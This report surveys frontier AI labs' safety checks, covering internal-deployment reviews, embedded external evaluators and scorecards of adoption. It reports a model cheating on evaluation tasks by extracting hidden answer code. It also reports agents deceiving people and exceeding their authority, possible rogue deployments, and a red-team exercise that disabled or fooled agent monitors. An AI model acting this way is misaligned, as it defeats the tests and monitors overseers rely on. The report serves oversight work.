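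The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion about the risk, and staff may already have been using the model for some time. Neither rule requires the company to finish an assessment before first use. The next risk report must explain how Anthropic decided to deploy such a model internally and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This gives managers a reason to be careful but can't reverse a bad decision.

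Anthropic has begun to review models before staff use them widely. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) describes a new 24-hour alignment review held before Mythos Preview was used more widely as an agent inside the company. The August risk report also covers this kind of review. According to thezvi's account of that section, the review is much shorter than the one before a public release, consists mostly of discussions among the people responsible, and relies largely on tests of earlier versions of the model. With Model 2, Anthropic also started in parts of the company with better controls.

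thezvi suggests that the main review should perhaps come before wide internal use, since that may be where the greatest danger lies. The difficulty is that some of the best evidence about a model comes from watching it do real work, and Anthropic uses reports from pilot use in its alignment assessments. A lab that insisted on having all the evidence first could never start. Beginning with a small group in a well-protected part of the company, as Anthropic did with Model 2, gets some of that evidence at lower risk. A day of tests and meetings followed by access for the whole company would not.

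OpenAI tests a model's alignment before its own staff use it. Several of the tests in Astra's system card are relevant to work inside a company, such as one that checks whether the model complies when a reviewer blocks its actions. The formal requirements are narrower. The OpenAI Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, applies its risk assessment to models used internally only "in some cases", to address the danger that a model will get around human oversight.

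### What companies said in 2025

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, asked companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whether outside safety tests were completed before or after staff began using the models widely. One company answered before, and another answered after. A third chose "partial", meaning that all the outside tests for hacking, scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) had come first. Answers in an earlier round of the survey, published as the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), included "partial" and "after".

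"Partial" is a better answer than it sounds, because those three subjects matter most when a model is used inside a company. Outside tests of whether the model would help an amateur make a weapon can more safely wait until shortly before public release. "After" means that nobody independent had checked the company's judgement before the model came into use across the company. The company may still have tested the model itself, since the question covered only tests by outsiders.

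The companies differed even more on what they required of themselves. One said it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, and another said it required the same effort as for a public release. OpenAI referred to its rule on Critical models and said it had no such models. This was a reasonable answer at the time, but it meant the rule had no practical effect until Astra reached the Critical level in 2026. These answers are the companies' own descriptions, and a short form can't show how demanding "the same effort" was.

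### A two-week wait

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would experiment with waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to train future ones, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. It had also limited staff use of one model while it continued testing.

The wait would give testers time to find problems before the new model writes training code or generates data for its successor. It would slow work less than a two-week halt, because the previous model can continue the same work. The delay still isn't trivial, since two weeks is a fifth of the roughly ten weeks between the releases of Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

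Two weeks should be long enough to notice a fault that shows up often in ordinary work. It would be much too short for the case described in Anthropic's April update, in which a model avoids detection for many months because it can't risk getting caught. Anthropic considered this very unlikely for models up to the level of Claude Opus 4.6, which it had released before Mythos Preview. If the company found a fault only after the wait, it would need to know which data and code the model had produced in the meantime, and OpenAI's guideline on tracing a model's later uses would become important.

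## What outside reviewers may test and what they found

When a lab tests its own model, its staff have already spent months on it, a bad finding can delay a valuable release, and the company decides how much to publish. Outside reviewers have less to lose from a bad finding and may look where the lab's testers didn't think to look. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against "self-confirmation" among the reasons for inviting them. But outsiders at first know far less about a model than the people who built it, so what they can add depends on how much the lab lets them see.

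### Testing a model from outside

METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 through an API, the connection developers use to send requests to a model. It could read the model's reasoning but ran only a few tests. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Three weeks later, METR (2026) reported on Claude Opus 5.5, which it had tried on five tasks during another ten business days of access.

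METR took no payment for either evaluation. It drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR signed off on the version in the system card. The Opus 5.5 summary covers only whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research. METR didn't check whether the model had crossed a threshold in Anthropic's policy or assess its alignment. Readers who see METR's name in a system card could easily assume that it checked much more.

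OpenAI gave deeper access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) received the finished model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, along with answers to questions about the company's own evidence. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating:

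| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Based on other scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities, it still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. METR therefore relied partly on OpenAI's scores for its main conclusion, even though it had an unfiltered model to test.

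METR found the cheating partly reassuring because the model misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI had caught incidents during internal use and reported them to METR. METR might worry more about a future model that seemed much better behaved, since it could have learned to avoid detection. METR says outsiders can't determine whether a model has done so without deep access to the company's internal systems.

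Reviewers can also examine a lab's methods without repeating its tests. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI retrained them as an attacker might, to see how dangerous they could become. Few outside groups have the equipment for such an experiment, so OpenAI sent reviewers its data and a description of the method. The reviewers recommended improvements over several weeks. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response and published its reasons for the suggestions it rejected.

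### Two reviews of Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6

A reviewer who reads a lab's risk report can challenge the whole argument, including parts that no test of the model would check. METR did this twice for Claude Opus 4.6.

The first review, by METR (2026) in March, covered the risk that the model would sabotage Anthropic's work. METR read an unredacted version of the company's report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, though not negligible. It disagreed mainly about the alignment tests, because it thought the model might have behaved better when it recognised that it was being tested. The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew about. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

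The second review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found a weaker argument. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, which would be alarming for a danger that Anthropic's report called very low.

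Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees it surveyed believed the model met the threshold. Five had at first answered differently, and Anthropic had contacted them individually before reporting the result. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct count was 15 who considered it unlikely and one who hadn't said. METR also thought the survey's title and wording might have nudged people towards low answers. It objected that AI could speed up research dangerously while people still chose the research's overall direction.

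METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use had given no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate research. If it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed.

METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, and wrote an updated review that dropped this objection. It published both versions and advised readers to use the original, which judged the report as Anthropic first wrote it (METR, 2026). METR, which had access to the company's correspondence, had found an error that readers of the public report could not have detected.

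Neither review could serve as a check before release. Both relied partly on what happened after the model's public release, and the second took nine weeks from the first shared documents to publication. Anthropic's current policy aims for faster reviews by sending reviewers its risk report within a week of sending it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and asking them for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive has already approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report, and may later require this.

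Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the report that an outside researcher couldn't judge its conclusions, though the trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them.

### Looking at whole companies

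In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the companies instead of a single model, and METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the work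 or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no extreme actions aimed at gaining long-term power.

A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's agents. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that a current model would find this very hard to do, because monitors can read its reasoning. That conclusion holds only while models keep doing their difficult reasoning in readable text.

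### What METR found about Anthropic's pace

In its most ambitious review so far, METR examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the review between August and October and interviewed about 15 employees. The team also studied data on staffing, computing power and the performance of unreleased models, but couldn't use those models freely or explore all of Anthropic's systems.

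METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other labs. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers. METR could publish its broadest conclusions, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

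METR had also seen the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but it sounded more definite than the analysis behind it. The difference mattered because Anthropic's definition of its threshold includes a doubling.

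*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, though the timing doesn't prove that the review prompted the decision.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It was preparing to do this kind of work itself, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

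Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company equipment and desks in its offices. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require redactions of some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). This is an improvement on the second Opus 4.6 review, when Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it didn't do so and removed nothing.

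Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which tests models for biological dangers, and with the consulting company Accenture. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the consulting company's part, which includes red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Johnson reported that all three organisations had evaluators inside Anthropic by late November.

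According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays Accenture and acknowledged when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, so it has more freedom than a small firm would. But it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers.

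### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" for independent evaluators in September 2026. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ considerably:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
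| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures its tests may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| Goodfire | Activity inside models, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

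Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of organisations but thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. Helping a company's researchers find faults in training is useful, but it doesn't give the public an independent judgement. Mowshowitz also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

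Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

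Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms for outside reviewers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have access to selected alignment tests, records of earlier training and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI covers computing costs, must approve the staff who take part, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. If Transluce objects to a redaction or a limit on its access, it can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also report which access requests OpenAI turned down.

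Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, so the public will learn nothing about them from the programme, even though its main advantage is that it lets outsiders examine a model before release. The committee, which has authority over the company, will receive the complete findings.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This is a serious weakness, because an employee worried about a cover-up is unlikely to want OpenAI included.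 OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

### Can a lab choose its own reviewer?

Labs decide which outside reviewers to invite, what to show them and, within limits, what they may publish. A lab could pick a friendly reviewer, steer reviewers towards questions unlikely to reveal problems, or stop inviting a reviewer whose findings embarrassed the lab.

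An invited reviewer can still be critical. METR called Anthropic's evidence on Opus 4.6 inadequate, found ways around the company's monitors and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed a threshold it said it hadn't reached. The companies allowed all of this to be published. However, these companies volunteered for scrutiny. xAI and the leading Chinese developers did not take part in METR's four-company assessment, and a lab that expects a bad review can decline to be reviewed.

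The contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025 require outside testers to get written approval before they publish, and treat the results of tests on an unreleased model as confidential. If OpenAI cancelled a model because a tester found something alarming, the tester would need the company's permission to tell the public. METR said OpenAI's review of its Sol report did not change the report's conclusions, and that both sides understood the review to be about confidentiality. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

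The newer agreements let reviewers say when a redaction affected their conclusions, which makes it harder for a company to present a heavily edited report as complete. Readers still can't tell whether the missing evidence would have changed their minds, so they have to trust the reviewer's judgement. Lawmakers, or a second evaluator with the same access, could check that judgement without making trade secrets public.

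OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is one of seven principles reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company broke its own rules, because publicity may get the company to act.

Payment puts a subtler pressure on reviewers. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result. But an evaluator that wants another contract still has a reason to be agreeable. Under Anthropic's policy, a team that relies wholly on AI companies such as Anthropic for its income and standing should not review the company's risk reports. A stricter rule barring anyone who takes a lab's money would leave few organisations with the staff to do the work until other funders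 step in.

Government testers are another option because they don't need a lab's fees. They may also have secret information about weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators can't see. OpenAI works with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute alongside its private assessors. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its embedded programme as fulfilling that pledge. Government testers still need access to the model and the company's records, and if the lab provides either voluntarily, it can limit their work much as it limits METR's.

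## How many leading labs had adopted each check by the end of 2025

METR and Apollo examined only labs that had agreed to the review, but a count of adoption also has to include labs that publish little and allow no outside review. The 2023 forecasting questions are about the share of leading labs that had adopted each practice, so the answers depend partly on which labs count as leading.

### Which labs count

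Under Sempere's definition, a lab needs a training run from the last two years that used at least a hundredth of the record computation at the time. For 31 December 2025, this covers runs since the start of 2024. A generous list has fifteen companies, some of them borderline:

- American: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (London-based but owned by Google), Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA
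- Chinese: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot AI
- European: Mistral

The list is uncertain because many of these companies don't disclose how much computation they use. Outsiders can estimate it if a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it learned from. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated the largest training run up to then at about 5 × 10^25 operations, which puts the cut-off at 5 × 10^23, well below V3's total.

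Seven months later, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.0 × 10^24 operations. By then xAI's Grok 4 had raised the record to about 5 × 10^26, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the cut-off to 5 × 10^24. Moonshot therefore doesn't count as a leading lab, although DeepSeek does because of V3, which took almost the same amount of computation. If the true record was half of Epoch AI's estimate, Moonshot would qualify too.

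Adoption rates depend heavily on how many labs are counted as leading. By the end of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published a safety framework, so adoption was 100% among those five. Of the ten other labs on a list of fifteen, only Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA had published one, which lowers adoption to 53%.

Computation may also be a poor measure of which labs are at the frontier. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their computation had typically been too high. Anthropic would still qualify today, since 10^26 is within a factor of 100 of any record up to 10^28. But a lab that inefficiently used 10^26 operations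 to train a mediocre model would also qualify. If another company raised the record above 10^28, Anthropic could drop off the list while selling some of the best models in the world.

The Future of Life Institute chooses companies mainly by how capable their models are. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, it used a public leaderboard, evidence of continued investment and a rule that North America, Europe and Asia must each have at least one company. This method also requires judgement. For example, the institute kept DeepSeek on the list although the company had no model in the top ten at the time.

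The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers eight companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The count below uses these eight because they are the best documented. Most of the seven other companies on the longer list publish less about their tests, so including them would usually lower the adoption rate.

### How the scorecards work

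METR reads companies' published policies and records which of nine elements each one contains, such as danger thresholds, security for the model's weights and conditions for halting development. In December 2025 the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all nine. xAI's had six, lacking conditions for halting development, a commitment to draw out a model's full ability, and a timetable for tests. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published no policy. METR's comparison is good evidence of which rules exist, but METR credits a company for an element even if the wording is weak or the company doesn't follow the rule.

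The Future of Life Institute looks more at what companies do. Its staff collect system cards, research papers, news reports and companies' answers to a survey. Outside experts then grade each company in six areas, judging for themselves which facts matter most, and the institute averages the grades. Only one of the six areas, risk assessment, is mainly about the tests that a company runs or commissions before release. The others include whistleblowing, watermarks and models' scores on public safety benchmarks, so a company's overall grade is a poor guide to its own testing. In July 2026, the institute ranked Z.ai above xAI overall, although Z.ai had an F for risk assessment and xAI had a D−. The institute also publishes the facts it gave the experts, which are more useful for a count than the grades.

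In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping their 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of those eleven may have had good security, since a company that protects its weights but discloses nothing about it would also score zero.

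Outsiders can check one of the Seoul commitments, the promise to publish a safety framework. Four more companies later joined the original sixteen signatories, and by December 2025 METR had found policies from twelve of the twenty. The signatories Mistral and Z.ai (which signed under its old name) still had no published framework in June 2026.

These scorecards aren't fully independent. The Future of Life Institute grades safety frameworks using criteria and evidence from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings, though the institute's panel decides the grades. If both find a framework weak, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

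### The count

The table shows how many of the eight labs had adopted each check. Confidence in a number is high if anyone can check it in a published document, medium if it depends on how one interprets the question or the document, and low if it rests mostly on companies' descriptions of their own private work.

| Check | Labs with a written policy | Labs with public evidence of running it | Main source | Confidence | Change by December 2026 |
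|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | 5, or 4 if the policy must set a timetable | 5, though Meta's was very short | METR; Future of Life Institute | High | Meta published a much fuller report |
| Tests for weapons and hacking | 5 | 4, with xAI's in less detail | METR; Future of Life Institute | High | Meta reported detailed tests |
| Tests for power-seeking or scheming | 2 | 3, but perhaps only 1 for power-seeking itself | METR; Future of Life Institute | Medium | Meta reported tests for loss of control |
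| Tests for manipulation | 1 | 1 | METR; Future of Life Institute | Medium | Anthropic reported simulated influence campaigns |
| Review before training | No reliable count | No reliable count | Frontier Model Forum | Low | OpenAI published guidelines |
| Checks during training | Up to 4 | No reliable count | METR | Low | Anthropic and OpenAI described their checks |
| Assessment before internal use | At least 1 | At least 1, for outside tests | Future of Life Institute's survey | Low | Anthropic added a 24-hour review |
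| Emergency procedure | 5 for stopping a release, 4 for stopping development | No reliable count | METR | Medium for policies | OpenAI paused training; Anthropic paused general releases |
| Outside testing before release | 5 mention some form of outside or internal oversight | 3, or 4 with Z.ai | METR; Future of Life Institute | Medium | Meta brought in several testers; Z.ai reported none |
| Access for other labs' researchers | None found | 2 | Anthropic and OpenAI | High | Labs gave nonprofits deeper access |

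Five of the eight labs (63%) had adopted risk assessment before deployment, the most popular proposal in the 2023 survey of experts. Under a stricter standard, xAI might not count, because its policy sets thresholds but no timetable for tests. That would leave four labs (50%).

On a generous but fair reading of the 2023 question, the share could be as high as 100%. Any risk assessment counts, so Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai might qualify by obeying Chinese law, which requires companies to carry out a security assessment before they offer certain AI services to the public. A national technical standard describes how to do it. But as the Future of Life Institute notes, no binding national rule in China explicitly covers frontier risks such as help with biological weapons. A count of labs that check for catastrophic dangers should therefore leave the three companies out.

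Even the labs with the strongest testing left gaps in it. Anthropic ran several biological tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, but none for chemical weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). xAI's model card for Grok 4.1, from November 2025, reports results on biology, chemistry and hacking but doesn't assign the model a danger level. The card also has no results on automated AI research, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all covered in their policies.

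The number of labs that tested for power-seeking depends on how directly a test must measure it. In 2025 Google DeepMind tested whether Gemini could act without its overseers noticing and whether it understood its own situation. A model would need both abilities to seek power in secret, but having them doesn't mean that it would do so. OpenAI's tests for deception have a similar limit. Anthropic came closest to the wording of the question when it listed power-seeking among the behaviours it had reduced in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A judge could reasonably count all three labs (38%) or only Anthropic (13%).

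Companies' written policies were a poor guide to how they tested for misalignment. Of the eight companies, METR lists only Google DeepMind and xAI as having policies that cover misalignment or loss of control. Anthropic and OpenAI still tested for deception and scheming, while xAI reported a narrower set of tests than either, on honesty and on flattering the user.

For manipulation, a lab had to test both whether its model can manipulate people and whether it tends to. Google DeepMind did both. Its researchers compared how often people changed their beliefs after talking to Gemini and after reading material that didn't involve AI. The odds of a change were up to 3.6 times as high with Gemini 3 Pro, a result below the company's alert level. The researchers also measured how often the model used manipulative techniques in simulated conversations. No other company in the group clearly met both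 conditions, so adoption was 13%, one of the lowest figures in the table.

The question about access for other labs' researchers has one of the clearest answers, although Sempere marked it as perhaps unresolvable. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's models and both published the results, under the title *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. That makes two of eight labs, or 25%. The models were already public, so the exercise couldn't have stopped their release. If only access before deployment counts, as in the 2023 survey, the public record shows no lab that had adopted this check.

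Any count of the leading labs that ran safety checks before or during training in 2025 would be a guess. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some of its members look for likely dangers before a large training run, but it doesn't name them. METR found that four of the eight labs had a policy on when to test, and that such policies typically include tests during training, but companies disclosed little about how often they ran these tests.

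### Where the scorecards disagree

Meta is the clearest case of two careful groups judging the same company differently. Its policy had all nine of METR's elements, as did Anthropic's, but the Future of Life Institute's panel gave that policy a D+ and Meta's risk assessment a D.

| Company | Elements in its policy (of 9), December 2025 | Grade for safety framework, December 2025 | Grade for risk assessment, July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
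|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | C+ | C+ | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | 9 | C+ | C | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | C+ | C− | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 9 | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | 6 | D+ | F | D | D− |
| Z.ai | No policy | D− | F | D+ | F |
| DeepSeek | No policy | F | F | D | F |
| Alibaba | No policy | F | Not graded | D | F |

Both verdicts on Meta can be right because METR and the institute assessed different things. METR recorded that the policy contained conditions for stopping and a plan for drawing out a model's full ability. The institute's panel considered how good the policy was and, under risk assessment, what Meta had reported about its latest model, Llama 4. The Llama 4 model card was very short, and by the panel's criteria Meta had shown little sign of following its own rules.

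METR and the Future of Life Institute also assess promises to halt development differently. METR credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta with setting conditions for a halt. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute concluded that the same four companies had weakened or abandoned their commitments to pause unilaterally. Timing explains some of the difference, because Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, after METR's comparison. But Google DeepMind and OpenAI had changed theirs before the comparison. A policy that lets a company continue if its rivals do can still count as having conditions for halting, even if that exception makes a halt unlikely.

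A one-grade change between editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) may reflect who was grading. Six of the seven companies graded in July 2025 got a higher grade for risk assessment in December, and five of those six got a lower one in 2026. So many companies are unlikely to have improved and then got worse together. DeepSeek went from F to D and back to F. The institute found no tests of dangerous abilities for its R1 model in July 2025 or for its V4 model in 2026. The grading panel had six members in July 2025, eight in December and seven in 2026, and each member decides how much weight to give each fact. The gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek is much better evidence of a real difference because it appears in all three editions.

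The institute also judges each company mainly by one model, so it can miss work on another. For its July 2026 edition, it assessed Claude Opus 4.7 and correctly found that the model's system card didn't mention an independent review of Anthropic's safety tests. METR had published such a review for the previous model, Opus 4.6, in March, but a reader of the institute's finding could wrongly conclude that nobody outside Anthropic had ever checked its evidence.

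Counting the labs that have ever run an uplift study would also give a higher number than counting those that run one for every new model. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had run one on the model it assessed. Anthropic had run two on Opus 4.6, including one in which specialists with doctorates tried to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. An outside laboratory had also run a randomised trial with several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, to measure how much they help beginners with physical laboratory work. Such studies are slow and expensive, so a lab may reasonably skip them for some releases.

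### No test, or no report?

A blank on a scorecard can mean that a lab didn't run a test or that it didn't publish one. According to the institute's latest information, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta named at least some of the outside testers they used before release. Z.ai answered in the survey that it had commissioned no such testing for GLM-5. The institute found no public mention of outside testing by DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral, and xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 didn't specify whether there had been any.

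Of the five, therefore, only Z.ai is known not to have commissioned outside tests. If none of the other four did, adoption was four out of nine, or 44%. If all four did so privately, it was eight out of nine, or 89%. The true figure is much more likely to be near 44%, because outside testing makes a company look good, which gives it a reason to mention the testers. But the evidence alone doesn't rule out 89%.

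Some labs can't fully report their testing. OpenAI told the institute that some outside evaluators, such as government testers in the United States and Britain, prefer to keep their full findings private. Chinese companies may also send evidence to a regulator without publishing it. The institute suggests that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises partly because their regulators have different expectations. The institute can't verify most individual claims that a company ran a test, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful.

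When a lab publishes nothing about a check, the strength of the evidence that it skipped the check depends on which check it is. A lab that ran thorough tests for biological weapons risks would usually want its customers and regulators to know, so a model card that doesn't mention them is fairly good evidence that the tests were missing or weak. A lab has less reason to publish an emergency procedure or a review of a planned training run, because doing so could reveal security measures or plans for new models. For those checks, silence is almost no evidence. Counting every silent lab as a "no" would therefore be roughly right for biological weapons tests but could be badly wrong for reviews before training.

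The main text of the institute's July 2026 report describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose whether outside tests came before or after broad internal use. OpenAI said they came after. But the detailed information given to the panel also has an entry for Meta, whose outside tests came first. The number of labs that reported testing before broad internal use is therefore zero based on the main text alone and one with the detailed information included.

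### What changed during 2026

Meta changed more than any other company in the group. For Muse Spark, the model it released after Llama 4, it published a report with test results on biology, chemistry, hacking and loss of control. Without safeguards, the model reached Meta's "high" risk level for chemical and biological weapons. Meta concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" and released the model. It gave outside testers, including Apollo Research, SecureBio and the security company Irregular, a version trained without the usual refusals. With this report, Meta would count fully in the rows on risk assessment, weapons tests and outside testing.

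Some companies became less open. xAI answered every earlier survey from the Future of Life Institute but not the one in 2026. Z.ai earned praise in December 2025 for letting outside evaluators publish their results uncensored, but then reported no outside testing of its next major model. Whether that is a step back depends on what the earlier evaluators examined and when. Mistral, new to the index in July 2026, came last. It had no safety framework and had published no tests of dangerous abilities for Mistral Large 3.

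Labs' written rules on pausing became weaker in 2026, but labs also began to pause in practice. In February, Anthropic gave up its firm promise to pause, and in November it held back the general release of new advanced models. OpenAI paused training for two weeks while it was rewriting its framework.

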